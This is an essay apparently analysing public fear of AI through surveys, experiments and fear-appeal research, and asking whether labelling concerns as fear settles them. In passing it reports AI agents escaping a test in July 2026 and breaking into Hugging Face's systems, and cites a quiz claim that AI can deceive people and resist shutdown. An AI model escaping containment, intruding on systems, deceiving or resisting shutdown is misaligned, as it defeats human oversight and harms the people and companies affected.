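Trust in AI predicted anxiety about twice as strongly as literacy did. The link between literacy and lower anxiety was also stronger among students who trusted AI more. According to the published coefficients, each extra point of literacy went with about 1.5 points less anxiety, on a scale from 21 to 105, among students whose trust was well above average, but only about 0.4 points less among those whose trust was well below it. If literacy does calm people, it apparently does little for those who distrust AI.

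Li and colleagues say AI literacy has an "anxiety-reducing effect", but concede that a survey taken at one time can't show whether literacy or lower anxiety came first. Students who are calm about AI may learn more about it. Lemay, Basnet and Doleck doubted in *Fearing the Robot Apocalypse* (2020) that making people readier for technology would relieve their anxiety much, because the anxiety comes partly from the real effects of automation and partly from popular talk of killer robots.

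### People who use it

Using AI is a different kind of familiarity, since someone can talk to a chatbot every day without knowing how it works. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July 2026 survey of 1,320 American adults, grouped by how often they had used AI in the past month. Light users had used it at most "a few times", and heavy users "many times" or "almost every day". The table shows the share of each group who expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years, with the share who expected a *very* negative effect in brackets.

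| Expected effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% (34%) | 40% (21%) | 29% (13%) |
| Education and skills | 49% (34%) | 42% (26%) | 31% (17%) |
| Children's safety online | 66% (51%) | 63% (41%) | 55% (30%) |
| Jobs | 58% (41%) | 59% (32%) | 57% (26%) |
| Privacy and data security | 68% (51%) | 69% (46%) | 69% (39%) |

Heavy users are much less pessimistic than non-users about AI's overall effect, but they are just as likely to expect it to harm jobs and privacy. The two groups differ in how bad they think that harm will be. The survey had only 253 non-users, so their figures could be off by about eight points either way, which is too little to explain the 25-point gap in the first row.

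These results could mean that using AI removes a general sense of foreboding but only weakens specific worries. They could also mean that people who expect AI to ruin the country refuse to use it. Annenberg had interviewed 1,241 of the same people in the spring, so it could check whether those who started using AI between the two surveys became more hopeful. Its published tables do not include that comparison.

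Americans' use of AI and their pessimism about it have both grown. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, according to Quinnipiac University. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who thought the same about education rose from 54% to 64%. Pessimism about jobs also grew.

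In Pew's polls, the public has not become calmer as chatbots have become familiar. But using AI could still make some people calmer. Bad news about AI may have made everyone more pessimistic, and users might have become even more pessimistic if they had never tried it.

People's own explanations suggest that experience with AI reassures some of them. Fischman's *The AI Paradox* reports that 74% of 1,008 Americans interviewed in December 2025 said they were not at all or only slightly afraid of AI. The most common reason was their own good experience with it. Nearly a quarter pointed to its mistakes, including one person who couldn't get usable instructions for a cheesecake and concluded that AI certainly couldn't take over the world. People reassured by AI's mistakes will lose that reassurance if it stops making them.

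The interviews deserve some caution. CloudResearch, which conducted them, was also promoting its interviewing software, and it did not weight the answers to match the population. Daily AI users made up 45% of its participants, about twice their share in Annenberg's spring survey.

### People who know what AI can already do

Learning about AI could make people more worried, because it includes learning about AI's dangers. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute. The institute wants stricter limits on the most powerful AI and published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it is not a neutral sponsor.

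Participants answered 16 questions about what AI can already do, such as whether it can translate correctly, feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Of these participants, 24% got at least 12 right (high knowledge), 61% got 8 to 11 right (moderate) and 15% got fewer than 8 right (low). They then read a description of "superhuman AI", which would far outperform the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, and judged possible reasons for and against developing it.

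| Good reason not to develop superhuman AI | High knowledge | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible human extinction | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| AI becoming impossible to control | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Power concentrated in whoever creates it | 75% | 65% | 48% |

This result contradicts the expectation that education reassures the public, but it comes partly from the quiz's choice of questions. Respondents got points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who follows alarming news about AI would score well on those questions and also have more reason to fear losing control of it. Bryson Gillette could check how much this matters by rescoring the quiz without those questions.

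Low scorers may also have weaker opinions about AI in general, since they were less impressed by some of its benefits too. Only 68% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, compared with 91% of high scorers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two groups agreed about some benefits of superhuman AI. For example, 55% of each group thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop it.

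The survey asked for judgements rather than feelings, but high and low scorers also differed in what they wanted. Among high scorers, 72% wanted superhuman AI developed only after someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable, or never developed at all. Among low scorers, 49% did.

High scorers on the quiz used AI about as much as other people did. Feeling knowledgeable was different from scoring well. People who called their own knowledge advanced or expert tended to think more like low scorers, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of low scorers. The students in Li and colleagues' study also rated their own knowledge, so their results may reflect confidence more than knowledge.

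People who say they know a lot about AI aren't always less worried about it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also the most likely to be very excited about AI (12% compared with 3%), so they may just hold stronger opinions of every kind.

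The same poll is a rough test of Johnson and Verdicchio's idea that informed people should watch the humans behind AI. Quinnipiac asked whether the people and organisations leading AI's development represented respondents' interests. Of those who claimed a great deal of knowledge about AI, 64% said no, compared with 29% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But 69% of the second group said they didn't know enough to judge, and almost all the rest said no. So people who feel informed are more likely to have an opinion about who runs AI, but most of the opinions in both groups are unfavourable.

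### People who build it

AI researchers know most of the facts about AI that an ordinary user lacks. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses from around the world to a survey in the summer of 2024, to which nearly 100,000 people who had recently published AI papers were invited. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Researchers at University College London read the 3,718 written answers and sorted them into 51 categories, with up to three for each answer.

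The most common worries were malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and job loss (7%). Only 3% named existential risk, and 1% said nothing worried them.

Many answers were vague. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, notes that few of those worried about misuse described a specific case. One wrote only that AI was a powerful tool that could be misused "in the wrong hands". A critic might well call that fear of the unknown if it came from a member of the public.

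Some of the other 97% may still take existential risk seriously, because the question allowed only one main worry. Many American voters, for example, apparently take extinction seriously but worry more about fake news. A further 4% named the problem of keeping AI under human control or in line with human values. Opinions may also have changed since the survey, which took place in 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents escaped.

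O'Donovan and colleagues compared some of the researchers' answers with a 2023 survey of the British public. When choosing from a list, both groups picked the same three main harms: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed much more on the benefits. Among the researchers, 9% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not improve people's lives at all, while 36% of the public did.

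This resembles the difference between Annenberg's heavy users and non-users. In both cases, the people more familiar with AI are more hopeful about it overall but share many of the others' worries. Education might therefore make the public more hopeful without easing their worries. But the researchers' optimism, like that of the experts in Brauner and colleagues' study, may come from their position as much as from their knowledge.

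Their optimism also varies from survey to survey. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) found that 46% of 76 AI practitioners and 83% of 212 members of the public thought AI's present effect on society was negative. The practitioners' figure is far higher than the 9% in the larger survey, but that survey asked people to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, not to judge its effect today. Loakman and Lin recruited through mailing lists and social media, so either group may be unrepresentative. About 30% of the public respondents worked in technology outside AI, and their views did not differ significantly from everyone else's.

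Expertise doesn't settle what people should fear. About half of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey thought that artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI able to do most intellectual work that people can, was inevitable. Those who did were more likely than those who disagreed to worry mainly about extinction or control (5% against 1%), and less likely to worry mainly about hype (2% against 10%). Researchers' fears depended partly on how powerful they expected AI to become, and nobody can yet check those expectations.

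Some researchers worried about the limits of their own knowledge. About 4% mentioned that they could not see how AI systems reach their answers, and one wrote, "We still lack a strong theoretical framework for what happens inside an AI." A few more doubted that experts understood AI's limits. A frightened person who learned about AI from these researchers might discover that nobody has the missing explanation. Most researchers, however, are evidently calm about this gap, and as a group they cared less than the British public about AI systems explaining their decisions.

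### Which unknown is left, and how to test it

A lack of facts that specialists have explains at most some of people's unease about AI. It could explain why people who know little are more anxious about using AI, and why non-users are gloomier about its overall effects. It can't explain why heavy users expect as much harm to privacy as non-users do, or why high scorers take the risks of superhuman AI more seriously. The idea that people fear what nobody knows, including experts, fits these results better, because learning about AI doesn't close that gap and may make people notice it. But high scorers could also know of more definite harms, so their answers don't confirm this idea.

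An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would recruit people who know little about AI and assign them at random to four groups:

- a lesson on how AI systems work and which decisions people make in building and running them;
- a lesson on what specialists cannot yet explain or predict about these systems;
- a month of guided practice with a chatbot;
- a lesson of similar length about something else, such as refrigerators.

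Before the lessons, right afterwards and a month later, everyone would rate their unease about AI from 0 to 10 and say in their own words what they were afraid of. They would also rate how well they understood AI and how well they thought its makers understood it. A short quiz would check whether they had learned anything, without giving points for knowing about dangers.

If people are afraid because they don't know what specialists know, the first lesson should reduce their unease, especially among those whose quiz scores improve. If they fear what nobody knows, the first lesson should do little, and the second should increase unease among those who had assumed that engineers understood everything. If they mainly worry about definite harms, neither lesson should matter much unless it changes how likely those harms seem. The translator could learn exactly how a chatbot produces a sentence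 and still expect to lose her job. If Johnson and Verdicchio are right, people who take the first lesson should talk less about machines that rebel and more about the companies that own them, even if their ratings stay the same.

The study would need about 400 people in each of two groups to detect a half-point difference between them four times out of five, if ratings typically varied by 2.5 points around their average. The lessons would also have to leave out promises and warnings. A lesson that describes a company's safety measures, for example, gives people facts and reassures them at once, so nobody could tell afterwards whether the facts or the reassurance had changed their ratings.

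Researchers should also compare people with different levels of AI literacy and different thinking styles, because the same information can affect them differently. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) examined how people seeking health information from a chatbot responded to learning about its risks. Afterward, people with low AI literacy trusted AI at a level closer to that of the high-literacy group, but only people with high literacy became more confident in deciding when to rely on it. Those who least enjoyed thinking analytically lost the most confidence. The study measured trust and confidence rather than fear, but a lesson about AI could likewise calm some people and unsettle others, and the average could then show no effect.

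## What do warnings, and the label of fear, do to the debate?

A true warning can still do damage if it draws attention away from something more urgent, and critics often accuse people who warn of extinction from AI of doing this. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that disputes the editorial, reports that they called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and wanted serious discussion of "actual risks" instead. Researchers can test the complaint about distraction because it is a prediction about where attention goes, but "fearmongering" is a judgement on the people who give the warnings and needs a different kind of answer.

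### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the prediction in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with the opening lines of an article, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read five about harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style.

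Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading about extinction changed the ratings.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
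| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few results will look significant by chance. The adjusted P values correct for this, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

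If warnings about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen. The only one that fell was expected impact in May, which people who had read headlines about extinction rated 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance. In June, with a larger sample, the difference was small and went the other way. The headlines did make AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants still thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Gilardi concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

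Participants read five headlines once, so the experiments can't show the effect of repeated warnings, such as those people see when they follow the news for a year. Some results are also hard to interpret because the control group read nothing. In February, people who read about extinction also gave higher ratings for immediate harm, but any alarming article about AI might have had that effect.

A more serious limitation is that people can give both kinds of harm a 9 out of 10, but a parliamentary committee that spends time on one has less for the other. Critics who speak of distraction are often thinking of money and officials' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted as an open question. It cites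 Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes premise by premise through the argument that talk of extinction distracts from current harms. It rejects most of that argument, partly because attention to current harms has not declined, and has sometimes grown, alongside such talk. But that attention might have grown faster without it. Researchers could test this by comparing research grants or committee hearings in countries where a prominent warning got a lot of coverage with those in countries where it got little.

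### Later tests of warnings about AI

A longer warning may have a larger effect. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. He then answered questions and counterarguments for most of an hour. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report 89 audience members' estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

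The audience members had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and their median answer beforehand was already 40–60%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. There was no comparison group, and some of the audience may have given the answers they thought the speaker wanted. It is still plausible that newcomers changed their answers most, because people who already knew the arguments had less to learn from the talk.

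Campaigners are more interested in whether a warning makes people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk ranked last. But the method only ranks messages against one another, so one theme would come last even if all of them made people act. The researchers work for campaign and policy groups that want the public to demand laws on AI, including laws against catastrophic risks. They propose to build that demand on worries about jobs and children. If this worked, present harms would draw attention to future ones, the reverse of what *Nature*'s editors feared.

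Real events may persuade people more than predictions do. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservatives and liberals who turned dials to show their reactions to messages about AI risk. The first script, played in July 2026, said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the firm replaced the appeal to the three men with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard of. Many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed like "implausible cases of fearmongering".

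Engagious doesn't report how many people took part, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. In the August version, it admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI was making people dumber with the claim that it was dehumanising them. Any of these changes could have helped. Participants also supported the six policies in the script, such as requiring companies to report incidents, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. So campaigners may not need to frighten people to win support for rules.

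Reassuring messages can change opinions about policy too. In an experiment with a representative sample of 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) found that people who read that AI was good for the environment became more optimistic about its environmental effects and less supportive of regulation. Research on how frightening messages affect the debate should therefore examine hopeful ones as well.

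### How fear appeals work

A *fear appeal* is a message that describes a threat in order to change what people think or do, such as a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. The communication researcher Kim Witte introduced her theory of these messages, the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995), she explains that people respond to a threat by making two judgements.

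People first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they give it no further thought. In 1988, American officials advised 80 million households to test their homes for radon, a gas that causes lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but few people responded because they thought their own homes were safe. Many voters think extinction is likely but don't rank AI among their main concerns, perhaps because the danger also seems remote from their own lives.

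If the threat does seem serious, people judge whether they can do anything about it. They ask whether the recommended action works (Witte calls this response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). Someone who believes that sunscreen works and that she can use it will wear it, and so controls the danger. Someone who thinks it is too late for sunscreen will try to control her fear instead, perhaps by refusing to think about skin cancer or by deciding that the warning is manipulative. The threat begins to outweigh the remedy at what Witte calls the *critical point*. Beyond it, a more frightening message should make people less likely to act.

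Witte connects this with risk researchers' map of hazards, which plots dread against the unknown. She suggests that dreaded hazards tend to be high in perceived threat and poorly known hazards low in efficacy, since people don't know what to do about them. A hazard that is both dreaded and unknown should then lead to denial and avoidance. She admits that the fit is imperfect. Still, it offers one reason why not knowing might matter, which is that people can't prepare for something if they can't say what it is. The translator can retrain, but it is hard to think of anything the retired nurse could do about her dread.

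Reassurance can also fail to tell people what they want to know. After the Chernobyl accident, European governments told people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, 11% of people wanted information about the risk of accidents, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. An AI company that publishes only a low estimate of the danger could make the same mistake.

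The theory is harder to apply to dangers that only governments can reduce. Witte counts angry protest by people living near a reactor as a way of controlling fear. But some of them may protest because they think it is the only way to get the reactor shut down. People who demonstrate against AI companies could also be trying to control the danger. Classifying them with this theory would require asking what they expect the protest to achieve.

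### How well fear appeals work

Researchers have disagreed about fear appeals for decades. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents argue that these appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with a total of 27,372 people. On average, people who saw the more frightening message were 0.29 standard deviations closer to the attitudes, intentions or behaviour it recommended than the comparison group, which is a small effect. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the more frightening message would be closer to the recommendation about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if the message made no difference.

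| | Average effect | Pairs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 58 |
| With a statement that the remedy works or that people can carry it out | 0.43 | 62 |
| Without such a statement | 0.21 | 56 |

The results support Witte's view that a remedy helps, but not the stronger claim that fear without a remedy backfires, because frightening messages that offered no remedy still had a positive effect on average. Individual studies varied widely, and some found that people moved away from the recommendation. Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude only that they could identify no type of fear appeal that reliably has this effect. The stronger claim still appears in more recent work, such as *Efficacy and Threat Language in PFAS Messaging*, a study of warnings about industrial chemicals in drinking water.

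In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, highly frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones. A campaigner who replaces a warning of a major cyberattack with a warning of extinction may therefore gain nothing. That might partly explain why existential risk did badly with Trippenbach and colleagues' respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues instead suggest, drawing on terror management theory, that people defend themselves against reminders of their own death. But Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions they drew from that theory and none held up, and whether a message mentioned death made no clear difference.

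These averages may not apply to AI, since 202 of the 248 samples concerned health. Health warnings usually recommend actions that directly protect the people who take them. The effect was also smaller in samples of the general population (0.14) than among university students (0.34), though that difference could be due to chance. Changes in attitude may also not lead to changes in behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covered 54 articles, but only one of them measured what people did. It found that frightening people made no difference to whether they got a tetanus vaccination.

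Fear appeals can also work when there is no danger. In one study in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection, warnings about marijuana had practically no effect on young people's intentions, while a warning about a made-up drug had an effect of 1.66, one of the largest in the collection. Presumably nobody had experience of the made-up drug to set against the warning. If the same is true of AI, warnings about unfamiliar systems may be especially persuasive, whether or not they are accurate.

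### A warning with a remedy and one without

Suppose a campaign group wants to warn the public about AI agents and has drafted two messages. The first reads:

> AI agents have already escaped from a test and broken into another company's computers. More powerful agents could shut down the hospitals and banks you rely on. The people who build them admit they can't fully predict what these agents will do.

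The second has the same three sentences and then continues:

> A new law would make companies test their agents in sealed-off systems and let independent inspectors check the results, as inspectors check aircraft. A five-minute call is enough to ask your representative to vote for it.

Both messages describe a severe threat to people's own lives, so readers should make Witte's first judgement the same way for both. In the second message, the comparison with aircraft suggests that the remedy works, and the five-minute call suggests that the reader can help. According to Witte, readers of the first message are more likely to stop following the news about AI, or to decide that the campaigners are trying to manipulate them. Tannenbaum and colleagues' averages suggest a milder difference, in which both messages work a little and the second works better. The call would also help because fear appeals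 are more effective when they ask for something people need to do only once. But the first message asks for nothing, so it is hard to say what would count as success.

The student who worries about loss of control might call his representative after reading the second message. The nurse might too, but she would have to believe much more than someone who buys sunscreen does: that her call will influence a vote, that the law will pass, that companies will obey it, and that foreign companies won't build the same agents without the tests. Participants in Engagious' focus groups doubted some of these steps. One liberal woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?", and some conservative men doubted that China would restrain itself.

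A campaigner could remove such doubts by promising that the law will solve the problem. This would probably make the message more persuasive, even if the promise were false. Research on fear appeals measures whether people do what a message recommends, so it can't be used to judge whether a warning or a remedy is sound.

### What changes when people call a claim fear

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test. Suppose someone had warned at the beginning of that year that agents could do this and attack another company. An engineer could have examined the claim by finding out how companies sealed off their tests and what agents had done in smaller ones. But if a critic had replied, "The doomers are scared of robots again," a listener who accepted that description would have wondered what made these people so anxious, whether they had watched too many films, and who paid them. She could have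 answered all of these questions without learning whether an agent could escape.

Such labels also contain claims. "Panic" implies that a concern is out of proportion, and "fear of the unknown" implies that information would ease it, so the translator's friends may send her an article about chatbots when she needs advice about her contract. "Doomer" groups people by their conclusion regardless of how sure they are, so it covers both someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and someone who puts it at 99%.

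Sometimes the label is accurate. The nurse says she is afraid but makes no claim about what will happen, so an engineer has nothing to check, and it is reasonable to ask her about the feeling. The student is afraid too, but he also makes a claim, and he is entitled to an answer to it.

The habit isn't limited to people who want AI to develop quickly. When Hoes announced her results online in April 2025, she said that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, welcomed the findings but objected strongly to this wording. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, one speaker attributes talk of extinction to men's anxiety about their status, and two others think fiction and culture have conditioned people to fear AI.

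Officials and executives who rejected Amodei's call to slow down in September 2026 mostly used arguments other than the label of fear. President Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" is a claim about the consequences of falling behind, which people can dispute without discussing anyone's feelings. Aidan Gomez's complaint about a cartel concerns the companies' motives and their competitors, and does not settle whether the agents are safe.

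### Why the origin of a belief doesn't refute it

The *genetic fallacy* is rejecting a belief only because of where it came from. A man may believe that his house has woodworm because he dreamed about it. The dream is a bad reason, but the house may still have woodworm, and he would have to look at the beams to find out. The same goes for a fear of AI that began with a film or an anxious temperament.

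The origin of a belief does matter when the belief is used as evidence. A stopped clock that shows ten past four may be right, but it is not evidence of the time, because it would show the same thing at noon. Similarly, a person's fear is evidence of danger only if she would be less frightened if there were no danger.

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability that a person would be afraid if AI were dangerous, divided by the probability that they would be afraid if it weren't. A listener who learns of the person's fear should multiply their own odds that AI is dangerous by this ratio. To use made-up figures, if the nurse would be afraid with a probability of 80% in either case, the ratio is 1, and her fear shouldn't change anyone's mind. If an engineer who has seen unpublished test results would be afraid with a probability of 60% if the systems were dangerous and 20% if they weren't, the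 ratio is 3. A listener who had put the danger at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should now put it at odds of 3 to 9, which is 25%.

If someone's fear was the only evidence, a critic who shows that it comes from films has a fair point. The listener should then go back to 10%, not to zero. If the frightened person also has an argument, the critic still has to answer it.

Who makes a claim can also make it more credible. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that if Hoes had a bias, her phrase "sci-fi doom" suggests it was against talk of extinction. Her finding that such talk doesn't distract people is therefore unlikely to be wishful thinking. But the same experiments found that people care more about current harms, a result that would have suited her.

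### Fear as evidence of danger

Some people make the opposite mistake and offer their own or someone else's fear as proof that AI is dangerous. Engagious' July script came close to this by asking people to worry because three executives did. Ajeya Cotra also came close when she said the break-in *felt* more than halfway to a takeover, as did the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, in a statement about what the people building AI believe. Jack Clark also expressed fear in his October 2025 essay, but he gave reasons for it.

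Researchers inside a company see things that outsiders don't, so their fear can be evidence of danger, provided that they would be calmer if what they saw were harmless. It is weaker evidence if people who were already afraid of AI are more likely to take these jobs. Their fear also matters less as the facts come out. Once outsiders can read the agents' messages, they can judge them directly, and Cotra's feeling counts mainly as the opinion of someone who has read more of them.

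Many frightened people don't necessarily provide much more evidence than one. If ten engineers had reached their views independently, and each view had a likelihood ratio of 3, a listener should multiply the odds by 3 ten times, which is a factor of about 59,000. If all ten had heard the same talk, their fear would count for little more than one person's. The 29 people who raised their estimates at Harvard had all listened to the same speaker for an hour. To judge whether they were right to raise them, a reader would need to examine his arguments.

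The test applies to calm people too. Six speakers in *Why They Disagree* blame complacency and denial for delays in making AI safe, because they think people react only to immediate crises. If that is true, most people would be calm whether or not AI was dangerous, so their calm is no evidence of safety. But it would be just as wrong to dismiss a sceptic's argument by saying that he is in denial. Under Witte's theory, calling a warning manipulative is one way people control their fear, which makes that dismissal tempting, but a critic who complains of fearmongering may be frightened or may have noticed that somebody is exaggerating.

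The conservatives in the focus groups seem to have applied something like this test. An executive might warn about his product because it is dangerous or because the warning is good for business, so his warning alone didn't persuade them. They were persuaded by the break-in, perhaps because they found it harder to imagine that happening with the agents under control.
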